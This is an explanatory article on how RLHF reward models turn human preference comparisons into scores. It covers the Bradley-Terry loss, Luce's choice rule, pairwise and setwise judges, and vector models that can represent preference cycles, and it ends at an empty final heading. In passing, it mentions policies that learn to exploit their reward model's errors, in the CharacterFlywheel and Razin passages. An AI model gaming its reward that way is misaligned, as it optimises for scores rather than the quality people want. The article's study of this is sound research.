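# Modelling human preferences over AI responses: single scores, joint comparison and distributions

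## From human comparisons to a reward model

A reward model is a machine-learning model that predicts how people would judge text, so that a developer can score millions of answers without asking anyone. It is central to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method that turned raw text predictors into chat assistants. The usual recipe follows InstructGPT, which OpenAI introduced in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Labellers first wrote examples of good answers for the language model GPT-3 to imitate. They then ranked the model's outputs, and OpenAI used those rankings to train it further by reinforcement learning. People preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

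Reinforcement learning needs a reward, so developers have to convert human rankings into one. Almost all of them use a formula that statisticians and psychologists worked out decades before language models existed. The formula relies on some assumptions about people.

### Collecting the judgements

An item of preference data consists of a prompt x, two or more candidate responses y, and a person's judgment of them. Lambert points out in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* that judging is far easier than writing. For example, most people can pick the better of two poems without being able to write either.

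Human judgements are collected in different forms. In Anthropic's early research, labellers read a whole conversation and marked their preference on an eight-point scale with no midpoint, so they had to favour one response. Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare language models, lets them choose a tie. ChatGPT has shown users two answers side by side. Image generators often show several pictures and record which one the user chooses, and many products collect only a thumbs up or down.

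Developers usually discard most of this detail before training by reducing each graded comparison to a pair, one response chosen and one rejected, so that "slightly better" and "far better" count the same. Meta tried to keep the grades for Llama 2 by adding a margin to the training loss, which pushed the two responses' scores further apart when the labeller's preference was stronger. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements at scale.

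Developers can handle longer rankings the same way, by splitting them into pairs. InstructGPT's labellers ranked between four and nine responses per prompt, which gives 6 pairs for four responses and 36 for nine. Pairs from one prompt overlap heavily, and a reward model overfits if developers shuffle them into the dataset as independent examples. OpenAI instead put all the pairs from a prompt into one batch and averaged their losses.

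Rating differs from comparing because the annotator sees only one response and gives it, say, 4 out of 5. Subtracting one rating from another turns ratings into comparisons, but *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Nvidia's paper on its dataset of the same name, reports that this produced comparatively poor reward models in early experiments. Two responses can both get a 3 for helpfulness even though a reader who sees them together prefers one. The paper suggests that people who rate responses one at a time may bring different expectations to the task from people who rank them.

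### The Bradley-Terry model and its loss

Suppose that every response has a score, r. The Bradley-Terry model then gives the probability that a person prefers response A to response B:

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The formula depends only on the difference between the two scores. If responses A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0, then A beats B with probability 0.73, B beats C with the same probability, and A beats C with probability 0.88. Two responses with equal scores each win with probability 0.5, and the probability never reaches 1, however large the difference.

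Ernst Zermelo introduced the Bradley–Terry model in 1929 to measure playing strength in chess, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised it in 1952 (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026, *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*). Chatbot Arena still uses it in much the same way, with whole language models as the players. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) cites a count of 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons. Since each comparison involves two models, that is an average of over 26,000 per model.

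In reward modelling, each player is a single response to a single prompt, and it typically appears in only one comparison. Sun and his co-authors stress that this is far too little data to estimate a separate strength for each player. A reward model instead computes the score from the text. It learns what winning responses have in common, so it can score a response that nobody has compared with another.

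Developers build such a model out of a language model. They add a small linear layer that takes the network's internal state at the last token of the response and returns one number. For each labelled pair they compute the score of the chosen response and, separately, the score of the rejected one. They then adjust the network to reduce the loss:

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

This loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the Bradley-Terry formula gave to the labeller's choice, so minimising it over the dataset is maximum likelihood estimation. The loss is 0.31 if the chosen response leads by one point and 1.31 if it trails by one point. The size of the gradient with respect to the score gap is one minus the predicted probability of the labeller's choice. It is 0.73 when the chosen response trails by one point, 0.27 when it leads by one point, and close to zero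 when the lead is large.

### Where the softmax comes from

One justification for the exponentials in the softmax comes from a model of choice that economists call random utility. Each response has a fixed score, but each time a person compares responses, they perceive each score plus a random error and pick the response that seems highest. Louis Thurstone proposed a version with Gaussian errors in 1927. If the errors are instead independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail, the choice probabilities follow the softmax exactly.

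Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, gives a short proof of this result, which he credits to Holman and Marley. A Gumbel error is minus the logarithm of an exponential waiting time T, the kind of wait that ends when a radioactive atom decays. Write the strength of a response as v = exp(r). Then:

r + error = log v − log T = log(v / T)

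The response that seems best has the largest v/T, and therefore the smallest T/v. Dividing an exponential waiting time by v gives another exponential waiting time, for an event that happens v times as often. So the choice works like a race between alarm clocks, in which each response's clock rings at its own rate v and the first to ring wins. At any moment t, all the clocks are still silent with probability exp(−t × total rate), and A's clock rings at rate v(A). Adding up over all moments leaves A's share of the total:

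P(A chosen) = v(A) / (v(A) + v(B) + v(C))

That is the softmax, and with only two responses on offer it is the Bradley-Terry model.

Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give strengths of 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so people shown all three responses together choose A with probability 0.67, B with 0.24 and C with 0.09. The odds of A against B are about 2.7 to 1 whether or not C is included, a property that R. Duncan Luce took as the axiom of his theory of choice in 1959.

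The same race produces a full ranking if the remaining clocks keep running. In this model, called Plackett-Luce, a person picks the best response, then the best of those left, and so on, with a softmax giving the probabilities at each step. The most likely order, A, B, C, has a probability of 0.67 × 0.73, or 0.49. Developers can train on the negative logarithm of this product instead of splitting rankings into pairs, as the developers of Starling, an early open model, did.

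For pairs, Gumbel and Gaussian errors give nearly the same predictions. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, Bradley-Terry predicts that A beats C 88% of the time, and Thurstone's Gaussian version predicts 89%. Yellott proved that pairwise comparisons cannot single out the Gumbel distribution, because other, rather odd error distributions give identical pairwise probabilities. The softmax requires Gumbel errors only when people also choose among three options. Nearly all preference data reach the reward model as pairs, so a good fit to them does not test the three-way shares of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

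The formula also does not specify where the error comes from. Sun and colleagues take as canonical the reading that a response has one true score, each annotator adds a personal bias to it, and the biased scores determine that annotator's choice. A probability of 0.73 then means that 73 annotators in 100 would choose A. But the mathematics is the same for one person who would choose A on 73 occasions out of 100, and one label per pair is not enough to distinguish the two cases.

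### Putting the scores to use

The simplest use of a trained reward model is best-of-N. The developer samples N responses from the policy (the language model, seen as a probability distribution over responses), scores them all and returns the one with the highest score. The policy does not change. Changing the scores without changing their order would lead to the same choice. The developer has to generate and score N responses for every one delivered.

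Reinforcement learning changes the policy. The language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more probable. A policy under this pressure can wander into strange text that happens to score well, so developers charge it for straying from a reference model, normally the model as it stood after imitating the written examples. Training maximises, on average over prompts:

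average of r(x, y) over the policy's responses − β × KL(policy, reference)

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy has an exact form, which Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, set out:

new probability of y = reference probability of y × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

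where Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. This is a softmax again, weighted by the reference model. If the reference model writes A, B and C equally often and β is 1, the best policy writes them with probabilities 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, the same shares in which people would choose them. Halve β and the figures become 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. With no penalty at all, the policy would write A every time. Unlike best-of-N, then, this procedure depends on the sizes of the gaps between scores, and a reward model that ranks A, B and C correctly but exaggerates A's lead will still distort the policy.

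### Two meanings of "pairwise"

A developer who builds a reward model makes three separate decisions, which descriptions of these models often run together. The model can read each response alone or alongside others. Its training labels can be comparisons or ratings. And it can return a number, a comparison between candidates or a probability distribution. The combinations are freer than they look:

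| Model | What it reads | What it learns from | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry reward model | one response | comparisons | a number |
| Rating regression | one response | ratings | a number |
| Pairwise classifier | two responses | comparisons | which is better |
| Language model prompted as a judge | often two responses | written instructions, sometimes labels too | a verdict, perhaps a tie |
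| Distributional model | one response | comparisons or ratings | a distribution over scores |

The word "pairwise" causes most of the confusion, because some papers use it to describe the training and others the input. In *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026), it describes the loss and its targets, including pairs that researchers construct from numerical ratings, so the ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model is pairwise. In *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, a pairwise reward model takes two responses as input and picks one, so the ordinary Bradley-Terry model is "pointwise". *PaTaRM* (2025) avoids this confusion by listing training data and input separately. It lists a scalar model as training on pairs and taking a single response as input.

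*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on chat models in production, describes two reward models that both started from the weights of Llama 3.1 70B and were trained on the same comparisons. The "pointwise" model scores each response separately and learns through the Bradley-Terry loss. The "pairwise" model takes in both responses together and classifies which is better. Reinforcement learning used the pointwise model's scores, and both models were used to measure win rates afterwards, partly to guard against a policy that had learned to exploit its own reward model. *Think Before You Score* (2026), on image generation, also uses comparison labels to train a model that scores images one at a time.

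A pairwise loss trains a model on comparisons between separately scored responses, while a model with pairwise input reads two responses at once. The dispute over how to model preferences is far more about the model's input and output than about the labels, and it has three main positions. The scalar view is that each response should get one number, computed without reference to the other candidates, and that a softmax over those numbers describes human choice well enough to train on. The joint view is that a judgement of one response can depend on the responses it is compared with, so the model should read the candidates together. The distributional view is that one number hides how widely judgements of a response vary, so the model should predict a distribution of scores.

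## The case for one score per response

The scalar reward model remains the standard design. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) calls Bradley-Terry training "the default objective" for pairwise preference data. The appeal of scalar models is partly practical, but their defenders can also point to a theorem showing that scores completely describe a person's choices if the person follows Luce's rule. If the rule is wrong, they can still argue that a reward model may only need to put responses in the right order.

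### Cost and convenience

A scalar model scores eight candidate responses in eight evaluations. A pairwise model that compares every candidate with every other needs 28, each with two responses as input. For K candidates, the scalar model needs K evaluations and the pairwise model needs K(K − 1)/2, so 500 candidates require 500 evaluations with the scalar model and 124,750 with the pairwise model.

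*Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026), on training software-engineering agents, describes one way to make fewer comparisons between an agent's attempts at a task. It schedules the comparisons like a Swiss-system chess tournament, which has a limited number of rounds and eliminates nobody. With this schedule, eight attempts need 20 comparisons instead of 28, though six attempts still need all 15. Reinforcement learning needs a number for each response, so the method then fits a Bradley-Terry model to the verdicts, which gives each attempt a number, and computes the reward from those numbers.

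The argument that single scores save computation is weaker for best-of-N, where the developer only needs to pick one response. A knockout tournament can do this for 500 candidates in 499 comparisons, and a setwise model can process several candidates at once.

Developers can also store a scalar score and reuse it. Adding a ninth response to a set of eight requires one more evaluation, whereas a full set of pairwise comparisons would require eight more. This assumes that adding a response does not change how people judge the others. If people think less of a response once they have seen a better one, its stored score is out of date.

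Scalar scores always produce a consistent ranking: if A scores higher than B and B scores higher than C, then A scores higher than C. A pairwise model can instead prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and its preference between two responses may change when they swap places. Sun and colleagues raise this problem about a network that takes both responses' embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent their text, as input. They add that such a network doesn't give either response a reward that is independent of the other. The value of guaranteed consistency depends on whether people's own preferences are free of cycles.

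A scalar model also has less to learn, because it assumes that a choice depends only on the difference between two separate scores. Sun and colleagues derive a bound on the error in a Bradley-Terry reward model's predicted probabilities. How fast the bound shrinks with more comparisons depends on the number of dimensions in one embedding, and a network that read two embeddings together would have twice as many. In an artificially small example, if the bound shrank inversely with the square root of the number of comparisons for two dimensions, it would shrink inversely with only the cube root for four. Reducing it tenfold would then take about 1,000 times as many comparisons instead of 100. If the scalar model's assumption is false, more data will not help it learn the preferences that depend on anything besides the difference in scores.

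### What the score means under Luce's rule

Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, worked out what a reward model has learned if its training succeeds completely. They start from a person with an "implicit preference distribution", p*, which is a probability distribution over all possible responses. The person chooses between two responses by Luce's rule:

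P(A over B) = p*(A) / (p*(A) + p*(B))

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with p* in place of exp(r). According to their first theorem, the training loss is at its minimum when, for every response y,

r(y) = log p*(y) + C

where C is the same constant throughout.

The proof is short. Apart from a term that training cannot change, the Bradley-Terry loss is the average KL divergence between the person's choice probabilities and the model's. That divergence is zero only when the two agree, so at the minimum they agree on every pair. The logistic function never gives the same output for two different inputs, so equal probabilities imply equal gaps:

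r(A) − r(B) = log p*(A) − log p*(B)

Rearranging gives:

r(A) − log p*(A) = r(B) − log p*(B)

The left side does not involve B, and the equation holds for every B, so both sides must equal a constant, C. In the running example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 correspond to p* values of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Their logarithms are −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41, so C is 2.41.

Dumoulin and colleagues checked the theorem on a toy problem in which each "response" is a number between −10 and 10. They gave a simulated annotator a p* with a narrow peak at −2.5, holding 40% of the probability, and a broader peak at 2.5, holding the other 60%. The narrow peak is taller, so this annotator picks −2.5 over 2.5 about 73% of the time, and picks either of them over 0 more than 95% of the time. The researchers drew 32,768 random pairs, used Luce's rule to generate a choice for each, and trained a small neural network on the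 choices with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. When they exponentiated the network's scores and scaled them into a probability distribution, it closely matched p*, including both peaks. Giving each response one score therefore does not limit a model to one favourite kind of response.

p* is a distribution over responses, and a scalar model already captures all of it. It is different from the distribution that a distributional model predicts, which covers the possible scores for a single response. If people follow Luce's rule, p* also determines the probability of every choice they make, so a joint or distributional model could at best match the predictions of a perfectly trained scalar one. Anyone who thinks scalar models miss something about human choices therefore has to show where Luce's rule fails.

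The theorem does not show that p* describes what a language model ought to write. Anyone whose choices fit the Bradley-Terry formula has a p*, because any finite set of scores can be exponentiated and divided by the total. Dumoulin and colleagues give an example where treating p* as a distribution to sample from is badly misleading. A language model's probability for a sentence is a product of one probability per token (a word or part of a word), so longer sentences tend to have much lower probabilities. The researchers trained a model only on sentences of 30 to 50 tokens and used it as a simulated annotator. Under Luce's rule, it chose sentences of 20 tokens or fewer over sentences of 30 or more 97% of the time, although it would almost never write a sentence that short. When they corrected for length by raising each sentence's probability to the power of one over its number of tokens, the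 figure fell to 5%.

Their second theorem covers this correction, along with any other rule of the form

P(A over B) = σ(Ω(A) − Ω(B)), where Ω(y) = f(y) × log p(y) + g(y)

for any function g and any positive function f. If the annotator and the model follow the same rule, perfect training still recovers the annotator's distribution. Every rule in this family subtracts one response's score from another's. Sentence length is thus a difficulty for interpreting the score as a log-probability, but scalar scoring survives it.

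Both theorems assume unlimited data, that every pair has some chance of appearing, and that training reaches the best possible fit. The toy problem came close to these conditions, with 32,768 comparisons to cover a single line. The same paper's language experiments used as many comparisons, but a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens and a limit of 50 tokens per sequence allow roughly 10^224 sequences. Dumoulin and colleagues leave open why preference training works as well as it does on so little data. They suggest that the pretrained model may already confine the search to plausible language, or that developers may be able to steer a model without learning the whole of p*.

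### Annotators who do not share one distribution

Dumoulin and colleagues also warn that the scalar model can fail even when every annotator follows Luce's rule. Suppose one person likes iced coffee and another likes hot coffee. For each comparison, an experimenter picks one of the two people at random, serves that person two cups at random temperatures, and records which cup they choose but not who chose it. A model trained on these records as if one person had produced them learns to serve lukewarm coffee, which neither person enjoys.

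The simulation used the same two peaks as before, now with a separate annotator for each. The iced-coffee drinker, whose favourite is at −2.5, makes 40% of the choices, and the hot-coffee drinker, whose favourite is at 2.5, makes 60%. In a simplified version, each person always takes the cup closer to their favourite. Against a random cup, the iced coffee then wins 70% of the time, a lukewarm cup at 0 wins 75%, and the hot coffee wins 80%. Both people often choose the lukewarm cup because so many of the alternatives are worse, so a score that follows the pooled win rates ranks it above the iced-coffee drinker's favourite.

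The trouble comes from averaging the choice probabilities of two people who disagree, because the average generally does not follow Luce's rule even when each person does. A single annotator who liked both iced and hot coffee would not cause it, since that is the original toy problem, which the scalar model solved.

The researchers repeated the test with language models. One simulated annotator liked short sentences and another liked long ones, and both used the length-corrected rule. The model trained on their pooled choices wrote medium-length sentences far more often than either annotator would have. When a single annotator liked both short and long sentences, the trained model correctly wrote both kinds.

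Dumoulin and colleagues call this problem "annotator misspecification". In the coffee example, they separated the two people by training a mixture of two models, without knowing who had made each choice, but the same approach failed on the language task. The problem limits the first theorem considerably, because developers often collect preference data from many annotators, and the theorem applies to the pooled data only if the pool behaves like one person following Luce's rule.

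### Getting only the order right

Best-of-N depends only on the order of the scores, so Sun and colleagues can defend scalar models without Luce's rule. A reward model that gives 50, 3 and −1 to responses with true scores of 2, 1 and 0 predicts choice probabilities badly but still picks the best response. They call preserving the true order "order consistency". Bradley-Terry training also aims for correct probabilities, which they point out is potentially a harder problem.

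The argument relies on a weaker assumption about annotators, that they are right at least half the time and more often when the true gap is larger. The Bradley-Terry and Thurstone models both satisfy it. Under this assumption, Sun and colleagues prove that a model that agrees closely enough with the annotators also mostly agrees with the true order. But to guarantee that a model orders 75% of pairs correctly, their bound requires it to disagree with at most about 0.4% of the labels. No model can agree with fresh labels more often than the labels are right, so a model can meet this requirement only if the annotators make almost no mistakes. Sun and colleagues treat error rates of 5% to 38% as realistic.

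Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, prove that a wide range of training losses can recover the true order of responses from noisy labels, including some losses that cannot recover the choice probabilities. The proof assumes unlimited data covering all pairs, and that people choose the truly better response more than half the time in every pair. Learning only the order can even work better. In one experiment, they simulated Bradley-Terry choices favouring the larger digit in 10,000 pairs of handwritten digits, flipped 30% of the labels, and trained models on the result. A model trained with the usual logistic loss picked the larger digit in 66% of test pairs, compared with 82% for one trained with the ramp loss, which learns only the order.

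Both papers assume that a true order exists. If most people prefer A to B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A, no set of scores can match the majority's preference on all three pairs, whatever loss the developer uses.

#### A classifier instead of Bradley-Terry

If only the order of the scores matters, a developer can train the scalar model more simply. Sun and colleagues split each comparison into two examples, label the chosen response "won" and the rejected one "lost", and train an ordinary classifier to predict the label from a single response. The score is the classifier's log-odds of a win. Because the classifier processes one response at a time, developers can use standard tools such as decision trees.

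This score estimates how often a response beats a random opponent. If A, B and C have Bradley-Terry scores of 2, 1 and 0 and each meets the other two equally often, they win 81%, 50% and 19% of their comparisons. The log-odds of these win rates are 1.42, 0 and −1.42, which keep the original order but widen the gaps. The order holds because the three face comparable opponents. If B only met C, and A only met a response with a score of 3, B would win 73% of the time and A 27%, and the classifier would wrongly rank B above A.

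Sun and colleagues compared the two approaches in more than 12,000 runs, using responses from six language models to prompts from two Anthropic datasets, one on helpfulness and one on harmlessness. They simulated the annotator with an existing reward model, making errors more likely when two responses had similar scores. They varied the number of labels from 5,000 to 40,000 and the error rate from 5% to 38%. For each test prompt, the newly trained reward model picked the best of 500 responses, and the existing reward model scored its choice.

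The classifiers generally did better than the Bradley-Terry models, even though the simulated annotators chose exactly according to a Bradley-Terry formula. Their performance also fell less as errors increased, and they stayed ahead at every dataset size in the main comparison. The Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. Evidently, a model based on a correct assumption about how annotators choose doesn't always give the best results when data is limited and noisy.

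The runs are much less informative about whether people have scalar preferences. The annotator was a scalar reward model, so a true order existed by construction, and best-of-500 depends only on order. The experiments therefore compare two ways of training a scalar model when the preferences being modelled are already scalar.

### When the size of the gaps matters

Even in reinforcement learning, which also depends on the gaps between scores, the correct order is enough for some improvement. Nishimori and colleagues prove that if a reward model ranks every response correctly, the best policy under a KL penalty has a higher average true reward than the reference model. But the improvement can be tiny. In the running example, with a reference model that writes A, B and C equally often and a β of 1, the average true score starts at 1. Training on the true scores raises it to 1.58, whereas training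 on scores of 0.02, 0.01 and 0, which have the same order, raises it only to 1.007.

A smaller β would fix that example, since it has the same effect as multiplying all the scores. But rescaling does not always help. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) show that even if a reward model ranks all responses perfectly, the policy can still improve very slowly when the responses it is likely to write get nearly equal scores. They prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as one over the cube root of the variance of those scores, so a thousandfold drop in variance makes the minimum time about ten times longer.

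To test this, they took an existing reward model as the true reward and made a copy that ranked responses identically but with smaller gaps between their scores. They also trained five ordinary reward models, which ordered only 59% to 66% of the policy's own responses correctly, and put all the rewards on a common scale. A 2.8-billion-parameter language model improved significantly more slowly with the perfectly accurate copy than with less accurate reward models. After one epoch of training, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with the variance of the scores and at −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. Accuracy still mattered in longer training because the true reward levelled off sooner under the imperfect models and could fall as the policy exploited their errors.

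Razin and colleagues confirm that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N, so the order argument is sound there if a true order exists. The argument is much less useful to developers who use reinforcement learning. If Luce's rule fails and they can trust only the order, they can expect some eventual improvement, but with no guarantee of how large it will be or how long it will take.

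## The case for judging responses together

There are two arguments for letting a model compare responses directly. The first is that a model may estimate the difference between two responses more accurately when it reads them side by side, even if every response has a true score. The second is that people's preferences may have a structure that no set of scores can reproduce, such as a cycle in which people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. A model that gives each response a single score would then get some choices wrong however much data it had. Evidence for one argument is often not evidence for the other, because reading two responses together could make a model more accurate even if nobody's preferences ever formed a cycle.

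### Reading two responses at once

Jiang, Ren and Lin (2023), in *LLM-Blender*, made the accuracy argument for a pairwise model now known as PairRM. They wanted to run 11 open-source language models on every prompt and keep the best answer. No single model was reliably best, and even Vicuna, the most frequent winner, came first on only 21% of 5,000 instructions. Good models often give answers of nearly equal quality, and short answers may differ by only a few words that greatly affect how helpful or harmful they are. Jiang and colleagues argue that scoring answers separately can miss such differences, and that even people find quality hard to gauge without a direct comparison.

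PairRM takes a single sequence containing the prompt, one candidate and then the other, with markers between them. Its attention layers can relate any word in one candidate to any word in the other. It returns a score for each candidate, and the gap between the two scores is its confidence that the first is better. The scores apply only to that pairing, so the same candidate may get a different score when paired with another response. The original training labels came from automatic metrics that measure how closely a candidate resembles a reference answer, not from human choices.

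PairPM, which Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Workflow*, built from Llama 3 8B, needs no new output layer. Its input lists the prompt, response A and response B, and it learns to write the letter of the better response. If the model gives the letter A a probability of p(A) and the letter B a probability of p(B), then:

P(A over B) = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B))

Dong and colleagues also trained an ordinary Bradley-Terry model from the same starting point on the same data. They tested it and PairPM on RewardBench, a benchmark that measures how often a model picks the better response in labelled pairs. PairPM scored 94.7% on the reasoning section, which covers code and mathematics, against 86.4% for the Bradley-Terry model. The gaps were much smaller on the other sections, where PairPM was ahead by 1.9 points on safety and 0.7 on difficult chat, and behind by 1.1 on ordinary chat.

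The result on reasoning fits the accuracy argument well. A model that is given two solutions together can compare them to find the step where they diverge, which is plausibly easier than judging either one alone. But the result doesn't support the expressiveness argument. Each RewardBench item has one response labelled better and one labelled worse, so a good enough scalar model could get every item right.

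#### Order effects and picking a winner

A pairwise model can give any probability to any pair, so it can represent cycles. Its judgement of a single pair can also change when the two responses swap places. Language models encode each word's position, and in most of them a word can attend only to earlier words, so the first response affects how the model processes the second but not the reverse. Both teams shuffled the order of the responses during training to reduce this effect.

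A more thorough remedy is to run every pair in both orders and average the results. If a model gives A a probability of 0.8 when A comes first and 0.6 when it comes second, the average is 0.7. This doubles the number of passes through the network. Jiang and colleagues' full comparison of 11 candidates takes 110 passes, where a scalar model would need 11.

The developer then has to turn these verdicts into one choice. Jiang and colleagues got the best results by adding up each candidate's confidence margins over all the others. They also offer a knockout method that needs fewer comparisons. It goes through the candidates in random order and keeps the winner of each comparison.

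Neither method handles cycles well. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, all by the same margin, their totals are tied. In the method that uses fewer comparisons, the last candidate always wins. In the order A, B, C, for example, A eliminates B and then C eliminates A, although B would have beaten C. So even with a model that can represent cycles, the developer still has to decide how to handle them.

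### Scoring a whole set in one pass

A setwise model avoids the growing number of comparisons by reading all the candidates together. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Judge Once*, built one for questions about images and videos. Its input is the prompt followed by every response, with a separator between responses. The network processes this sequence once, and a small output layer turns its internal state at the end of each response into a number. Training applies a softmax to the numbers and raises the probability of the response that the annotators ranked best:

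loss = −log [exp(r(best)) / (exp(r(1)) + … + exp(r(N)))]

With two responses, this is the Bradley-Terry loss. Unlike in a scalar model, a response's score can change when the other candidates change, so the odds between A and B can shift when C joins the set. PairRM and PairPM cannot represent this shift because their comparison of A with B does not take C as an input. Whether people's choices shift in this way is an empirical question. Developers who use joint comparison give up the reusable scores of a scalar model.

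The design also treats the candidates unequally, because each response can attend only to earlier ones. The model scores the first response in isolation and can use the full set only when it scores the last. Yang and colleagues shuffle the order during training to discourage a bias towards any position.

Judging responses together saves more time when they share more of the input. With four responses to a question about a video, one joint pass was up to 3.9 times faster than four separate passes, because the network processed the long video only once. With images, where the responses make up more of the input, the joint pass was about twice as fast.

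#### Accuracy of the setwise model

Yang and colleagues compared joint and separate scoring on six benchmarks, using 73,000 training examples and two 4-billion-parameter base models. With Molmo2, joint scoring averaged 64.8% and separate scoring 54.0%. With Qwen3-VL, joint scoring averaged 65.1% and separate scoring 63.0%, but separate scoring did better on all three benchmarks of paired responses to images. Joint scoring did better with both base models on the two benchmarks that required picking the best of four responses. With Qwen3-VL, it picked the best response to an image question 58.8% of the time, compared with 49.6% for separate scoring.

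This comparison changed both the training objective and whether the model read the responses together. The joint models learned from a softmax over the whole set, whereas the separate models learned from pairs. A scalar model can also train on a softmax over several separately computed scores. Without testing that setup, it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from reading the responses together.

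The gain is also unlikely to come from expressing cycles. One of the best-of-four benchmarks uses about 94,000 human comparisons of answers to video questions, and these contained cycles. Yang and colleagues treated the cycles as noise and removed them, which cut the number of recorded preferences from 57,998 to 45,036. Scalar scores could therefore also express the rankings that models must recover on this benchmark.

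Showing a model more candidates does not always help it. Yang and colleagues also tested models that write out their verdicts. They first had the models compare all six pairs among four image responses and counted the wins, then asked them to pick the best of the four directly. R1-Reward, a reward model that normally compares pairs, fell from 58.8% to 40.0% when choosing directly. Qwen3-VL-32B, a general-purpose model, rose from 60.8% to 67.5%, and GPT-5 hardly changed.

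Yang and colleagues used the setwise model as the source of rewards to train Molmo2 with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The policy's win rate on WildVision, a test of open-ended answers about images, rose from 54.6% to 60.2%. With a reward model that scores responses separately, the best of several training configurations reached only 55.8%. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to the direct contrast between candidates, but a reward model that was simply more accurate could have produced the same improvement. They tested the accuracy of joint scoring on sets of up to four responses, so its performance on larger sets is unknown.

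### Comparing vectors instead of scores

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, put the argument from expressiveness in its purest form. Their General Preference Model processes each response separately, as a scalar model does, but returns a vector (a list of numbers) instead of a single score. In the simplest case, A has the vector (a₁, a₂) and B has (b₁, b₂), and the model compares them as follows:

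s(A over B) = a₁b₂ − a₂b₁

P(A over B) = σ(s(A over B))

For longer vectors, the model applies the same formula to each successive pair of coordinates and adds the results. In matrix notation, this is s(A over B) = ⟨R v(A), v(B)⟩, where v(A) and v(B) are the vectors and ⟨ , ⟩ is the dot product. R rotates each pair of coordinates by 90 degrees, so that (a₁, a₂) becomes (−a₂, a₁).

R is a skew-symmetric matrix, so swapping A and B only reverses the sign of the score. If A beats B with probability 0.7, B beats A with probability 0.3, whichever response comes first. Zhang and colleagues point out that models that take a pair of responses as input remain highly asymmetric even after developers shuffle their training data.

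The Bradley-Terry model is a special case. Give every response a vector of the form (r, 1), where r is its scalar score, and the formula becomes

s(A over B) = r(A) × 1 − 1 × r(B) = r(A) − r(B)

In the running example, responses A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0, and their vectors are (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 1). The probability that A is preferred is 0.73 against B and 0.88 against C, the same as before.

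#### A cycle of three responses

Now place the three vectors on a circle of radius one, 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.866), C = (−0.5, −0.866)

Applying the formula to each pair gives:

s(A over B) = 1 × 0.866 − 0 × (−0.5) = 0.866

s(B over C) = (−0.5) × (−0.866) − 0.866 × (−0.5) = 0.866

s(C over A) = (−0.5) × 0 − (−0.866) × 1 = 0.866

Since σ(0.866) is 0.70, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 0.70. No scalar model can represent this cycle, because its scores always form a ranking.

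For vectors of length one, the score is the sine of the anticlockwise angle from the first vector to the second. A response therefore beats everything in the half-circle anticlockwise from it and loses to everything in the half-circle clockwise from it. Responses that all lie within less than half the circle can be ranked in order, while responses spread around the whole circle can form a cycle.

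Zhang and colleagues scale their vectors to length one and weight each pair of coordinates by an amount that depends on the prompt. Without those weights, the score could not exceed 1 and the probability could not exceed 0.73, so they divide the score by 0.1 during training. That would raise the probability in this example from 0.70 to 0.9998.

#### What the vectors can represent

According to Zhang and colleagues' expressiveness theorem, this method can represent any pattern of pairwise preferences among a finite list of responses. Suppose a table scores each of K responses against each of the others, with s(B over A) always equal to −s(A over B). Then some set of vectors with 2K coordinates reproduces the table exactly.

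The proof constructs the vectors. Every vector has one pair of coordinates for each response on the list. In A's vector, the first number in a pair is 1 if the pair belongs to A and 0 otherwise. The second number is half the score of the pair's owner over A. When the formula compares A with B, every term cancels except two:

½ s(A over B) − ½ s(B over A) = s(A over B)

The equality holds because the two scores are opposites.

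A second theorem shows that, when K is even, K coordinates are enough to represent every possible pattern of preferences among K responses. Eight coordinates, the most that Zhang and colleagues used, are therefore enough for any pattern among eight responses, but not for every pattern among 500. Both theorems apply to a table of preferences that is already known, so they do not show that a network can learn suitable vectors from the text of responses it has never seen compared.

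Like a scalar model, the General Preference Model runs its network only once for each candidate, and comparing any two of the resulting vectors takes just a few multiplications. Unlike PairRM, however, it has to compress each response into a few numbers without access to the other response, so it cannot compare two solutions line by line. The main argument for it is therefore that it can represent a wider range of preferences than a scalar model can.

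#### Tests on constructed cycles

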